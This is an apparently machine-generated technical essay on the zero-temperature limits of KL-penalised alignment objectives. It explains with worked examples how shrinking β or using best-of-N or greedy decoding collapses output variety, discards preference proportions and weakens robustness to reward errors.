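# Zero-temperature limits of alignment objectives and what they throw away

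## What temperature means in an alignment objective

Alignment training changes which responses a fluent language model gives, to make them more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. Most methods use a training objective with two terms. One term raises the reward, a score meant to measure the quality of a response. The other is a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, that keeps the model close to its version before this stage of training. Researchers call β the temperature because the optimal response probabilities follow the same formula as the probabilities of a physical system's states at a given temperature. When β is high, the model barely changes. As β falls towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the responses with the highest reward.

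Developers often work near zero temperature. They shrink or remove the penalty, generate many responses and keep the top one, or run the finished model so that it always picks the most likely next token. Each method replaces a weighted choice with a hard maximum, and each has practical advantages. The losses are harder to see because the reward does not measure variety, reliable confidence or resistance to mistakes in the reward.

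### Models as distributions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response, so for a fixed prompt the model is a probability distribution π over responses y. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) build their argument on this view of a model in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that reinforcement learning treats the model as a device for choosing the best action, whereas a generative model should capture a diverse range of samples.

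Two measures of such distributions recur. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures spread: it is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a model π and the reference model π_ref, the model before the alignment step, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

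This sum is zero only when π and π_ref agree everywhere, and swapping them changes its value. Alignment training uses the order shown, which averages over the trained model's own responses, so the sum is large when π gives substantial probability to a response that π_ref almost never produces. Training code samples responses from the model in training, computes their log-probabilities under both models and takes the difference, instead of summing over all possible responses, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

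### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward starts as a pile of comparisons. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, then show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The usual statistical account of those choices, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

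P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring response 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2, and 73% when it is 1. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to make the recorded choices probable by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss depends only on gaps between responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The trained network gives a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality developers want. Reinforcement learning then samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

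Some tasks can be scored without raters. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, give a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. *DAPO* (2025), another published recipe for training models to reason, uses 1 and −1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes that the mathematics of the objective stays the same and only the source of the reward differs.

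### The penalised objective and its optimum

In both settings the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward of the model's responses minus β times the divergence from the reference model. Suppose for the moment that π could be any distribution at all. Define the tilted distribution

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

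r(y) = β log( π_β(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the π_ref terms cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J reaches its maximum exactly when π equals π_β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) also shows from the same identity that, even if a network cannot represent π_β, maximising J over the distributions it can represent brings it as close to π_β as possible in this divergence.

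Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. On this reading, a low β means treating the reward as very strong evidence.

β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Published values of β, such as 0.001, are therefore hard to compare unless the rewards have similar ranges. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, so it does not matter here that the Bradley–Terry model leaves that constant undetermined.

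### A worked example

The table shows the tilted distribution at three temperatures for a prompt with four possible responses. A and B are equally good and fairly common under the reference model, C scores a little higher but is rarer, and D is bad. Values are rounded to two decimals, and the last two rows use natural logarithms.

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
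| A (proxy reward 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| B (proxy reward 1.0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C (proxy reward 1.2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1 |
| D (proxy reward 0) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.90 |
| Entropy | 1.14 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0 |

The exponential factor favours C over A by a ratio of exp(0.2/β). At β = 1 this ratio is 1.2, which makes little difference. At β = 0.1 it is 7.4, enough to make C more probable than A, even though C started with a lower probability. At β = 0.01 it is about 485 million.

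At β = 0.1, the bad response D already has a probability of around one in a million, so lowering β further removes almost no bad output. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected reward by 0.08 and eliminates A and B, which have nothing wrong with them. If the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry model, the 0.2 gap between A and C would mean that 45 in 100 raters preferred A. An error of 0.2 in the reward model could also produce C's entire lead.

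### Three places where practice takes the maximum

Training with little or no penalty maximises expected reward. With β set to exactly zero, the reference model drops out of the objective, and developers no longer need to run it alongside the model in training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for dropping the penalty. Doing so saves memory and computation, and the penalty is less needed with a rule-based verifier than with a learned reward model, which is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. Hu and colleagues present the omission as part of a minimalist recipe with fewer settings to tune: a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, a 0/1 reward, no penalty and no entropy bonus. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because training a model to produce long chains of reasoning moves it far from its starting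 point anyway. The practice has since spread. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert counts the large open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, among those whose recipes have no KL penalty.

Setting β to zero is not quite the same as letting it approach zero. Dymetman shows, and *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) confirms, that with 0/1 rewards the limit keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, while at β = 0 every distribution over correct answers scores equally well.

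Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the reference model, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds β to this procedure by choosing among the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. As β goes to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. If β is fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as N grows.

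In ordinary best-of-N, the number of samples plays the role of the temperature. In the example with N = 4, best-of-N returns C whenever C is among the four draws, which has probability 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 0.48. The full distribution is about 0.33, 0.20, 0.48 and 0, nearly identical to the tilted distribution at β = 0.126. With N = 16, the probability of C rises to 93%. How closely the two distributions match depends on the rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) identifies cases in which they coincide exactly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a three-response example with reference probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In that example, best-of-N stays far from the best achievable trade-off until N is around 50.

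Best-of-N also limits how far the model moves from the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most log N − (N−1)/N. Earlier papers used this formula as the exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. For N = 4 the bound is 0.64, while the actual divergence in the A–D example is 0.33. The same paper shows that the winner beats a single sample from the reference model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16.

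Greedy decoding takes its maximum when the finished model generates text. It emits the model's most probable token at every step, and no reward is involved. Its appeal is output that stays the same from run to run, but *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) gives the standard warning that greedy text can be overly conservative and repetitive. The output can also vary on shared servers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, obtained 80 different completions from 1,000 greedy runs of a large open model. The differences came from how the server grouped requests for processing, and they disappeared with software that made the output independent of the grouping.

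### Two temperatures

The sampling temperature T and the coefficient β are both called temperature, which causes confusion. T divides the logits before softmax, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, higher values flatten them, and T → 0 gives greedy decoding. T acts on single tokens during generation, through the model's own probabilities, whereas β acts on whole responses through the reward.

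Lowering T favours responses that were already common, while lowering β favours responses that score well, so the two can push a model in opposite directions. If A, B, C and D are treated as single tokens, applying T = 0.5 to the reference model changes their probabilities to 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, and at T = 0 only A is left. Lowering β on the same four responses ended with only C.

The formulas are still related. If the reward were the reference model's log-probability, the tilted distribution would be proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is the reference model at sampling temperature T = β/(1+β). *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives this kind of equivalence for a single decoding step. In that sense, greedy decoding is also a zero-temperature limit, with likelihood in place of reward.

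The equivalence does not hold for a whole response. A model might start with token X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, where X leads to ten equally likely endings and Y leads to one. Greedy decoding then picks X and produces a response with probability 0.06, although the response that begins with Y has probability 0.40. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes a toy language model in which raising the T applied to each token lowers the entropy of the complete text.

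### Predicted losses and kinds of evidence

In theory, shrinking β reduces variety, because probability moves away from acceptable responses that score slightly below the best. It should also worsen calibration, because when a model answers C every time, its answers no longer reflect any uncertainty between C and A. Finally, it should weaken protection against reward errors, because a hard maximum selects responses with mistakenly high scores as readily as good ones.

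Better rewards would help with only the last of these. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response were the best, nobody would want a model that generates only that response. They add that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, which matters for safe use when the stakes are high.

Proofs about the tilted distribution hold for every reward and reference model that meet their assumptions, but they describe an optimum, and training may stop well short of it. Zhao calls the result an idealised calculation, and Fan notes that the algorithms used in practice optimise approximations to the objective. So a short run at β = 0 could easily end up closer to the reference model than a long run at β = 0.01.

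If an experiment changes only β, any difference in the results can be attributed to β, at least for that set-up. Such experiments do not always agree. In an ablation for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with β = 0.001 pulled the model back towards its reference in the second stage of training, and accuracy on a mathematics competition stalled. The developers set β to zero for their released models. An ablation in *Ring-Zero* (2026) favoured keeping the penalty. Without it, the probabilities computed by the training software drifted apart from those computed by the software generating the text, and the reward crashed, while the run with the penalty remained stable. These runs started from different models, and neither result shows how the penalty affects variety or calibration, which have to be measured separately.

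Released models show what happens at full scale, in systems that people use, but they differ in starting model, data, algorithm and length of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of β. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, lists four recipes that omit the penalty and still achieve strong performance, including *DAPO* and the recipe of Liu and colleagues, and two that keep it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, with substantial reported improvements.

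## Theory: which outputs survive when the penalty vanishes

As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution keeps only the responses with the highest reward, in the proportions that the reference model gave them. The proof is short. Let M be the highest reward and Y* the set of responses that reach it. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the tilted distribution by exp(−M/β) leaves its value unchanged and gives

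π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(−(M − r(y))/β) / Σ π_ref(y′) · exp(−(M − r(y′))/β).

For a response in Y*, the gap M − r(y) is zero, so the exponential factor equals 1 at every temperature. For any other response the gap is positive and the factor tends to zero. The denominator therefore tends to π_ref(Y*), the total reference probability of the top responses, and

π_β(y) → π_ref(y) / π_ref(Y*) for y in Y*, and 0 for every other y.

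The proof requires that some response reaches M and has positive probability under the reference model. A response with zero reference probability has zero probability for every β, however good it is.

If only one response is best, it receives all the probability. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this version of the limit for image generators and explicitly assumes a unique best output. That assumption is reasonable for a learned reward model, which rarely gives two outputs exactly the same score, but an automatic checker that returns only 0 or 1 often produces ties.

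If C's reward in the A–D example is lowered from 1.2 to 1.0, A, B and C tie for the highest reward. The limit then gives probability 0.53 to A, 0.32 to B and 0.16 to C. Entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.99 instead of to zero, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.05 instead of 1.90. Dymetman shows that this divergence is −log π_ref(Y*) in general, so the limit is further from the reference model when that model gave the top responses less probability.

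Several outputs survive in the limit only if their scores are exactly equal. A difference of 0.001, which no rater could detect, is enough to eliminate the lower-scoring outputs. If A and B score 1.0 and C scores 1.001, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34 at β = 0.001, but C has more than 99.9% at β = 0.0001.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because any positive β leaves every output with a nonzero probability. That premise is correct if the reference model gives every output some probability. But in the original example, with C at 1.2, A's probability at β = 0.01 is about seven in a billion, so a user would almost never see it.

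### Setting β to exactly zero

With β = 0, all distributions over the tied responses score the same. In the tied example, a model scores 1.0 whether it always answers A, gives A, B and C a third each, or keeps the reference proportions. The training algorithm and its random samples determine which distribution the model ends up with.

For any positive β, the distribution that keeps the reference proportions scores higher than any other distribution over the tied responses. Its margin over another distribution is β times the difference in their KL divergences, so the margin vanishes as β does. The divergence is 0.69 for always answering A and 0.05 for keeping the proportions, which makes the margin 0.64β, or 0.00064 at β = 0.001. At that β, a model that kept the proportions but produced the bad response D once in a thousand times would score below one that always answers A, so even a very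 small error rate outweighs the preference for variety.

Which outputs survive also depends on which penalty vanishes. Some recipes add an entropy bonus to the reward, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. As that bonus shrinks to zero, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over the tied responses, with a third each for A, B and C. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue that this is the right target because, if some correct answers later stop working, it leaves the most probability on the remaining ones in the worst case. They also state that the uniform distribution is the exact optimum for any sufficiently small bonus. That is slightly too strong, since any positive bonus leaves some probability on wrong answers.

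### Collapse with a perfect reward

Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that a faulty reward or a search that misses good answers can make it worse but does not cause it. Even with a perfect reward and uniform sampling from all possible texts, maximising expected reward would put all probability on a single best text, because moving any probability to another text would lower the average reward.

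This result about the optimum is proven, but whether the optimum is undesirable is a separate judgement. Korbak and colleagues discuss a possible exception, where someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. They answer in part that a model's single most likely output is often poor, and that methods drawing on the whole distribution improve on it. This doesn't fully address the exception, because the most likely output need not be the one with the highest reward.

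Their solution is the KL penalty, which they say preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. But it does this only if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward.

### Small reward gaps, large probability gaps

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the penalised objective has a diverse optimum at all. Their main tool is the ratio of two responses' probabilities in the tilted distribution. The constant Z cancels, leaving

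log( π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

The ratio between two responses' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, as it did for A and C. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor above 10⁴³. In practice, such an optimal policy gives a single answer, even though β is still positive.

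When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero at every β and the reference ratio does not change. In the tied example, A remains 3.3 times as likely as C at every temperature. A correct but unusual solution that is a thousand times rarer than the standard one at the start stays a thousand times rarer. Better exploration would not change this, because it is a property of the optimum.

With unequal rewards, one value of β makes two responses equally likely:

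β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ).

For A and C in the original example, this is 0.2/1.20, or about 0.17. Above that value the optimum favours the common response, and below it the better-scoring one. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained model switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They also use the equation to design a remedy that raises the reward of each good but rare response just enough to make it as likely as a common one.

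The paper presents both results as reasons for collapse, but only unequal rewards at low β remove variety that the reference model had. When rewards are equal, the optimum adds no variety, and it has a single dominant answer only if the reference model already strongly favoured one correct answer.

### Why the direction of the KL divergence does not settle it

The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL. Swapping the arguments gives forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, and some researchers have proposed a forward penalty, hoping to preserve variety.

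The textbook description comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A family flexible enough to match the target reaches it either way. So the question becomes what the target is, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the penalty changes the target. With a forward penalty the optimum is

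π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula holds when the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward.

For a response that falls short of the top reward M, this probability is less than β · π_ref(y) / (M − r(y)). It therefore shrinks in proportion to β, much more slowly than under the standard reverse penalty, but it still goes to zero, so the same responses survive under both penalties. Tied responses again keep their reference ratios. In the original A–D example at β = 0.1, the forward penalty is more concentrated, giving C a probability of 0.64 compared with 0.58 under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves 0.04 for A and B together, while the reverse penalty leaves almost nothing.

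The direction a training run uses is not always clear. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports small experiments in which one method of estimating the reverse penalty's gradient followed the forward divergence instead, and training converged to a different model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, may unintentionally have done the same.

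### Right-or-wrong rewards and the filtered model

With a 0/1 reward, the tied responses are simply the correct answers. Let p be the share of the reference model's outputs that are correct. The limit is then the filtered model, π_F, which assigns π_ref(y)/p to each correct answer and zero to each wrong one. Dymetman shows why it is a natural target. For any distribution q that produces only correct answers,

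KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(q ‖ π_F) + log(1/p).

The last term is fixed, so the filtered model is the fully correct distribution closest to the reference model.

Dymetman also proves that the tilted distribution approaches it in one direction of KL divergence but not in the other. The forward divergence has the exact value

KL(π_F ‖ π_β) = log( 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−1/β) ),

which tends to zero with β. The reverse divergence, KL(π_β ‖ π_F), is infinite at every positive β. The tilted distribution always gives wrong answers some probability, the filtered model gives them none, and the sum therefore contains the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero.

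Penalised training amounts to minimising a reverse divergence from the tilted distribution. Replacing that target with the filtered model would make the loss infinite for every network with softmax outputs, because such a network always gives wrong answers some probability. Dymetman recommends objectives that stay finite, such as KL(π_F ‖ π). This objective measures the distance to the filtered model, whereas a forward penalty measures the distance to the reference model.

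The 0/1 case also gives β a concrete meaning. If μ is the share of correct outputs in the tilted distribution, then

β = 1 / ( log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − p)/p ) ).

Getting 90% correct outputs requires a β of 0.228 when the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.455 when it is right half the time. A reference model that is already right 90% of the time needs no training, so β is infinite. Dymetman concludes that using the same β for different base models confuses the strength of the penalty with the quality of the base model, and proposes setting a target for μ instead.

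With rewards of 0 and 1, raising the share of correct outputs from 10% to 99.9% requires only β = 0.11. At β = 0.001, the optimum contains practically no errors and is indistinguishable from the filtered model. If a model trained at that setting has much less variety than the filtered model, it is because training did not reach the optimum.

### When the network cannot represent the filtered model

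A network may miss the optimum because no setting of its weights produces it. A language model writes from left to right, but in the filtered model the probabilities of early tokens may depend on a condition that the checker applies at the end. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some standard language models and simple checkers, no model of this type can match the filtered distribution.

In that case, training has to choose among imperfect models. For two models π and π′ with shares of correct outputs μ and μ′, the difference in the objective is

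J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · ( KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ).

When β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference in divergence. The network can most easily become accurate by memorising one correct answer, since it only has to make the right next token likely at each position. To reproduce the full spread of correct answers, it has to coordinate probabilities at every point where the text could branch. Dymetman therefore expects a low β to push training towards very few answers.

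The equation is exact, and the existence of unreachable filtered models is proved. The argument that this leads to collapse in practice is qualitative. Dymetman calls it a prediction based on how such models behave, not a formal guarantee.

In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens and each text is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible texts. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. About 35% of the reference model's outputs are correct. The model being trained is a bigram model, which sees only the previous token, so its last token cannot depend directly on its first. Dymetman maximised the penalised objective by gradient ascent, computing every quantity exactly.

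| β | Entropy | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over many texts |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

The reference model's entropy is about 3.1 and the filtered model's is about 2.0. Training lowered the entropy to 0.04, far below the filtered model's, and the same pattern appeared with eight random reference models.

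The bigram restriction, to which Dymetman attributes the collapse, explains only part of it. In a bigram model that is always correct, each middle token must determine the last token, and therefore also the first. Such a model can produce at most three different texts, so perfect accuracy rules out six of the nine. But a bigram model can still spread probability over 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions. Keeping the reference proportions among those three would be just as accurate as always writing 000 and would lie closer to the reference model, so it would score higher at every positive β. The collapse from three texts to one must therefore come from gradient ascent failing to find the best bigram model.

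Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. Gradient ascent at low β still collapsed when the model being trained could see both previous tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

Dymetman's comparison shows that the bigram class in this example contains more varied models, but the one closest to the filtered model in forward KL is far less accurate. It is correct only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model.

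### How training picks a winner

If the optimum does not determine the result, the path of training does. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that path in an idealised setting. The model chooses directly among a fixed list of outcomes, with one logit for each, and the logits follow the exact gradient of expected reward in continuous time. There is no penalty and no sampling noise. If p_i is the probability of outcome i, r_i its reward and r̄ the model's current average reward, the logit of outcome i rises at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), and so

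d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄).

When two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more probable one increases its lead, because the gradient weights each outcome by p_i, the probability that the model already produces it. Correct answers that are already common therefore receive more reinforcement than rare ones.

In the tied A–D example, solving these equations numerically gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 by the time the bad response D has fallen from 5% to 0.1%. In the limit of the penalised objective, their probabilities were 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

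The theorem supports a weaker claim than Sinha and colleagues' description of the process as exponential and unavoidable. With exact ties, r_i − r̄ shrinks as the model stops making mistakes, which weakens the driving force. In the A–D example, A's lead over C keeps growing, but only as a power of training time. Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty also changes the objective and therefore the equation, although Sinha and colleagues say the equation holds regardless of either, so long as the objective remains expected return.

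The result also depends on the optimiser. The natural gradient is a variant of gradient ascent that measures step size by the change in probabilities instead of logits. In the same setting it removes the factor p_i, leaving d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j, which is zero for a tie. Training with no penalty would then end at the filtered model. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows more generally that, in problems with many successive decisions, this kind of training converges to a projection of the starting model onto the set of optimal ones. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) also finds a bias towards variety in a different family of algorithms. Collapse at β = 0 therefore depends on the algorithm, although ordinary gradient ascent on logits is closer to what developers use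 for language models.

Real training also estimates the gradient from samples, which adds a source of collapse that the idealised equation leaves out. GRPO draws a small group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. Even if all correct answers start equally likely, one will appear more often by chance and receive more reinforcement. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with three correct outputs. Without a penalty, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary output when all three started equally likely, and otherwise onto the one that started most likely. An answer that becomes rare has little chance to recover. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups, and it receives no direct reinforcement in the rest.

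In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyze a model that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that without a penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, end up choosing only one of the good options. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE converges to a distribution that keeps the good options in their starting proportions, as the limit theorem suggests.

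That guarantee applies to the end of training, which a real run may never reach. In the logit model, the penalty's correction to an outcome is proportional to β times the outcome's current probability, so it is extremely slow when β is small and the answer has already become rare. This would explain Dymetman's finding that gradient ascent collapsed even when the filtered model was attainable.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that self-reinforcement cannot by itself explain why some updates let a model solve new problems while others only narrow its answers, because it is present in every update. The paper's explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the probability that 256 attempts all fail is about 10⁻¹⁵.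 Further training on such a problem can hardly extend what the model can solve, but it continues to concentrate the answers.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to point the other way. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models, and finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model. It also gives a theoretical argument for this tendency. The filtered model has the smallest divergence of any fully correct distribution, so reinforcement learning would preserve variety if it always minimised divergence among fully correct solutions. If it only keeps the divergence small, the outputs can still become substantially concentrated. In the A–D example, the 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 split has a divergence of only 0.18 from the reference model, compared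 with 0.69 for always answering A, but B and C have each lost nearly half or more of their original probability.

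## Theory: what happens to disagreement and confidence

At any positive temperature, someone who knows β can work out the reward from the optimal model. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution shows that the reward equals β log( π_β(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant. In the A–D example at β = 0.1, the ratio of C's probability to A's is 7.4 times its value under the reference model, and 0.1 · log 7.4 is 0.2, the gap between their rewards.

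Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that, under mild assumptions, this expression can represent every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the constant. Losing the constant does no harm, but β must be known because the optimum depends only on r/β, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also notes. Without β, one could learn that the gap between C and A is a sixth of the gap between C and D, but not the size of either gap.

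In the limit, one can recover only the set of best responses. The limiting model in the original example always answers C, and would still do so if A scored 1.19 or −50, or if D scored higher than A. Research on inferring rewards from behaviour has found the same contrast. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and describes exactly which rewards fit a given policy when the objective includes an entropy term. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a greedy policy shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

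In practice the information disappears before β reaches zero. At β = 0.01, A's optimal probability is about seven in a billion, so training on the model's own samples would almost never draw A and could not set that probability accurately. The gaps remain readable in principle, because a computer can calculate the log-probability of a response that the model would almost never produce.

### When people disagree

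Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and 70% of people prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A a reward lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In general, if a share p of people prefer A, the optimum of the penalised objective satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = ( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) · ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

With an even reference model, A gets 70% at β = 1, about 84% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, in an analysis based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2. As β approaches 0, majorities of 51% and 99% produce the same model.

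The reward model correctly predicts that 70% of people will choose A, but the reinforcement-learning stage discards that proportion. Setting β = 1 preserves it only because Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in log-odds. If developers rescale the rewards, the value of β that preserves the proportion changes too.

Whether the proportion is worth preserving depends on why 30% of the choices favour B. Pooled comparisons look the same whether 30% of people firmly prefer B or everyone picks B 30% of the time through inattention. Slocum and colleagues concede that favouring the majority can be useful in the second case, because it removes noise much as a majority vote does. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in one of their training datasets and say much of it is probably random.

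### Separating spread from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), which is large when the trained model produces responses that are improbable under the reference model. Lowering β weakens the pull towards the reference and the reward for variety together. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own coefficient and maximises

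E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α), so α determines how sharply the model favours high rewards. Setting α = β restores the standard objective. With α = 1, the model's odds equal the population's odds multiplied by the reference model's odds raised to the power β. The table gives the resulting probability of A when 70% of people prefer it.

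| | Reference gives A 10% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| Standard, β = 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 65% | 70% | 74% |

The entropy term inside the KL penalty is the only part of the standard objective that favours variety for its own sake, and removing the penalty would send A to 100%. Slocum and colleagues call the penalty a cause of lost diversity, but the formula supports a narrower diagnosis, that diversity is lost because one small coefficient weights both the entropy term and the pull toward the reference model.

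Soft Preference Learning is also equivalent to sampling whole responses from the standard optimum at temperature α/β. Its optimum is the standard optimum raised to the power β/α and renormalised, so responses keep the same rank order. Raising the temperature T token by token can change that order.

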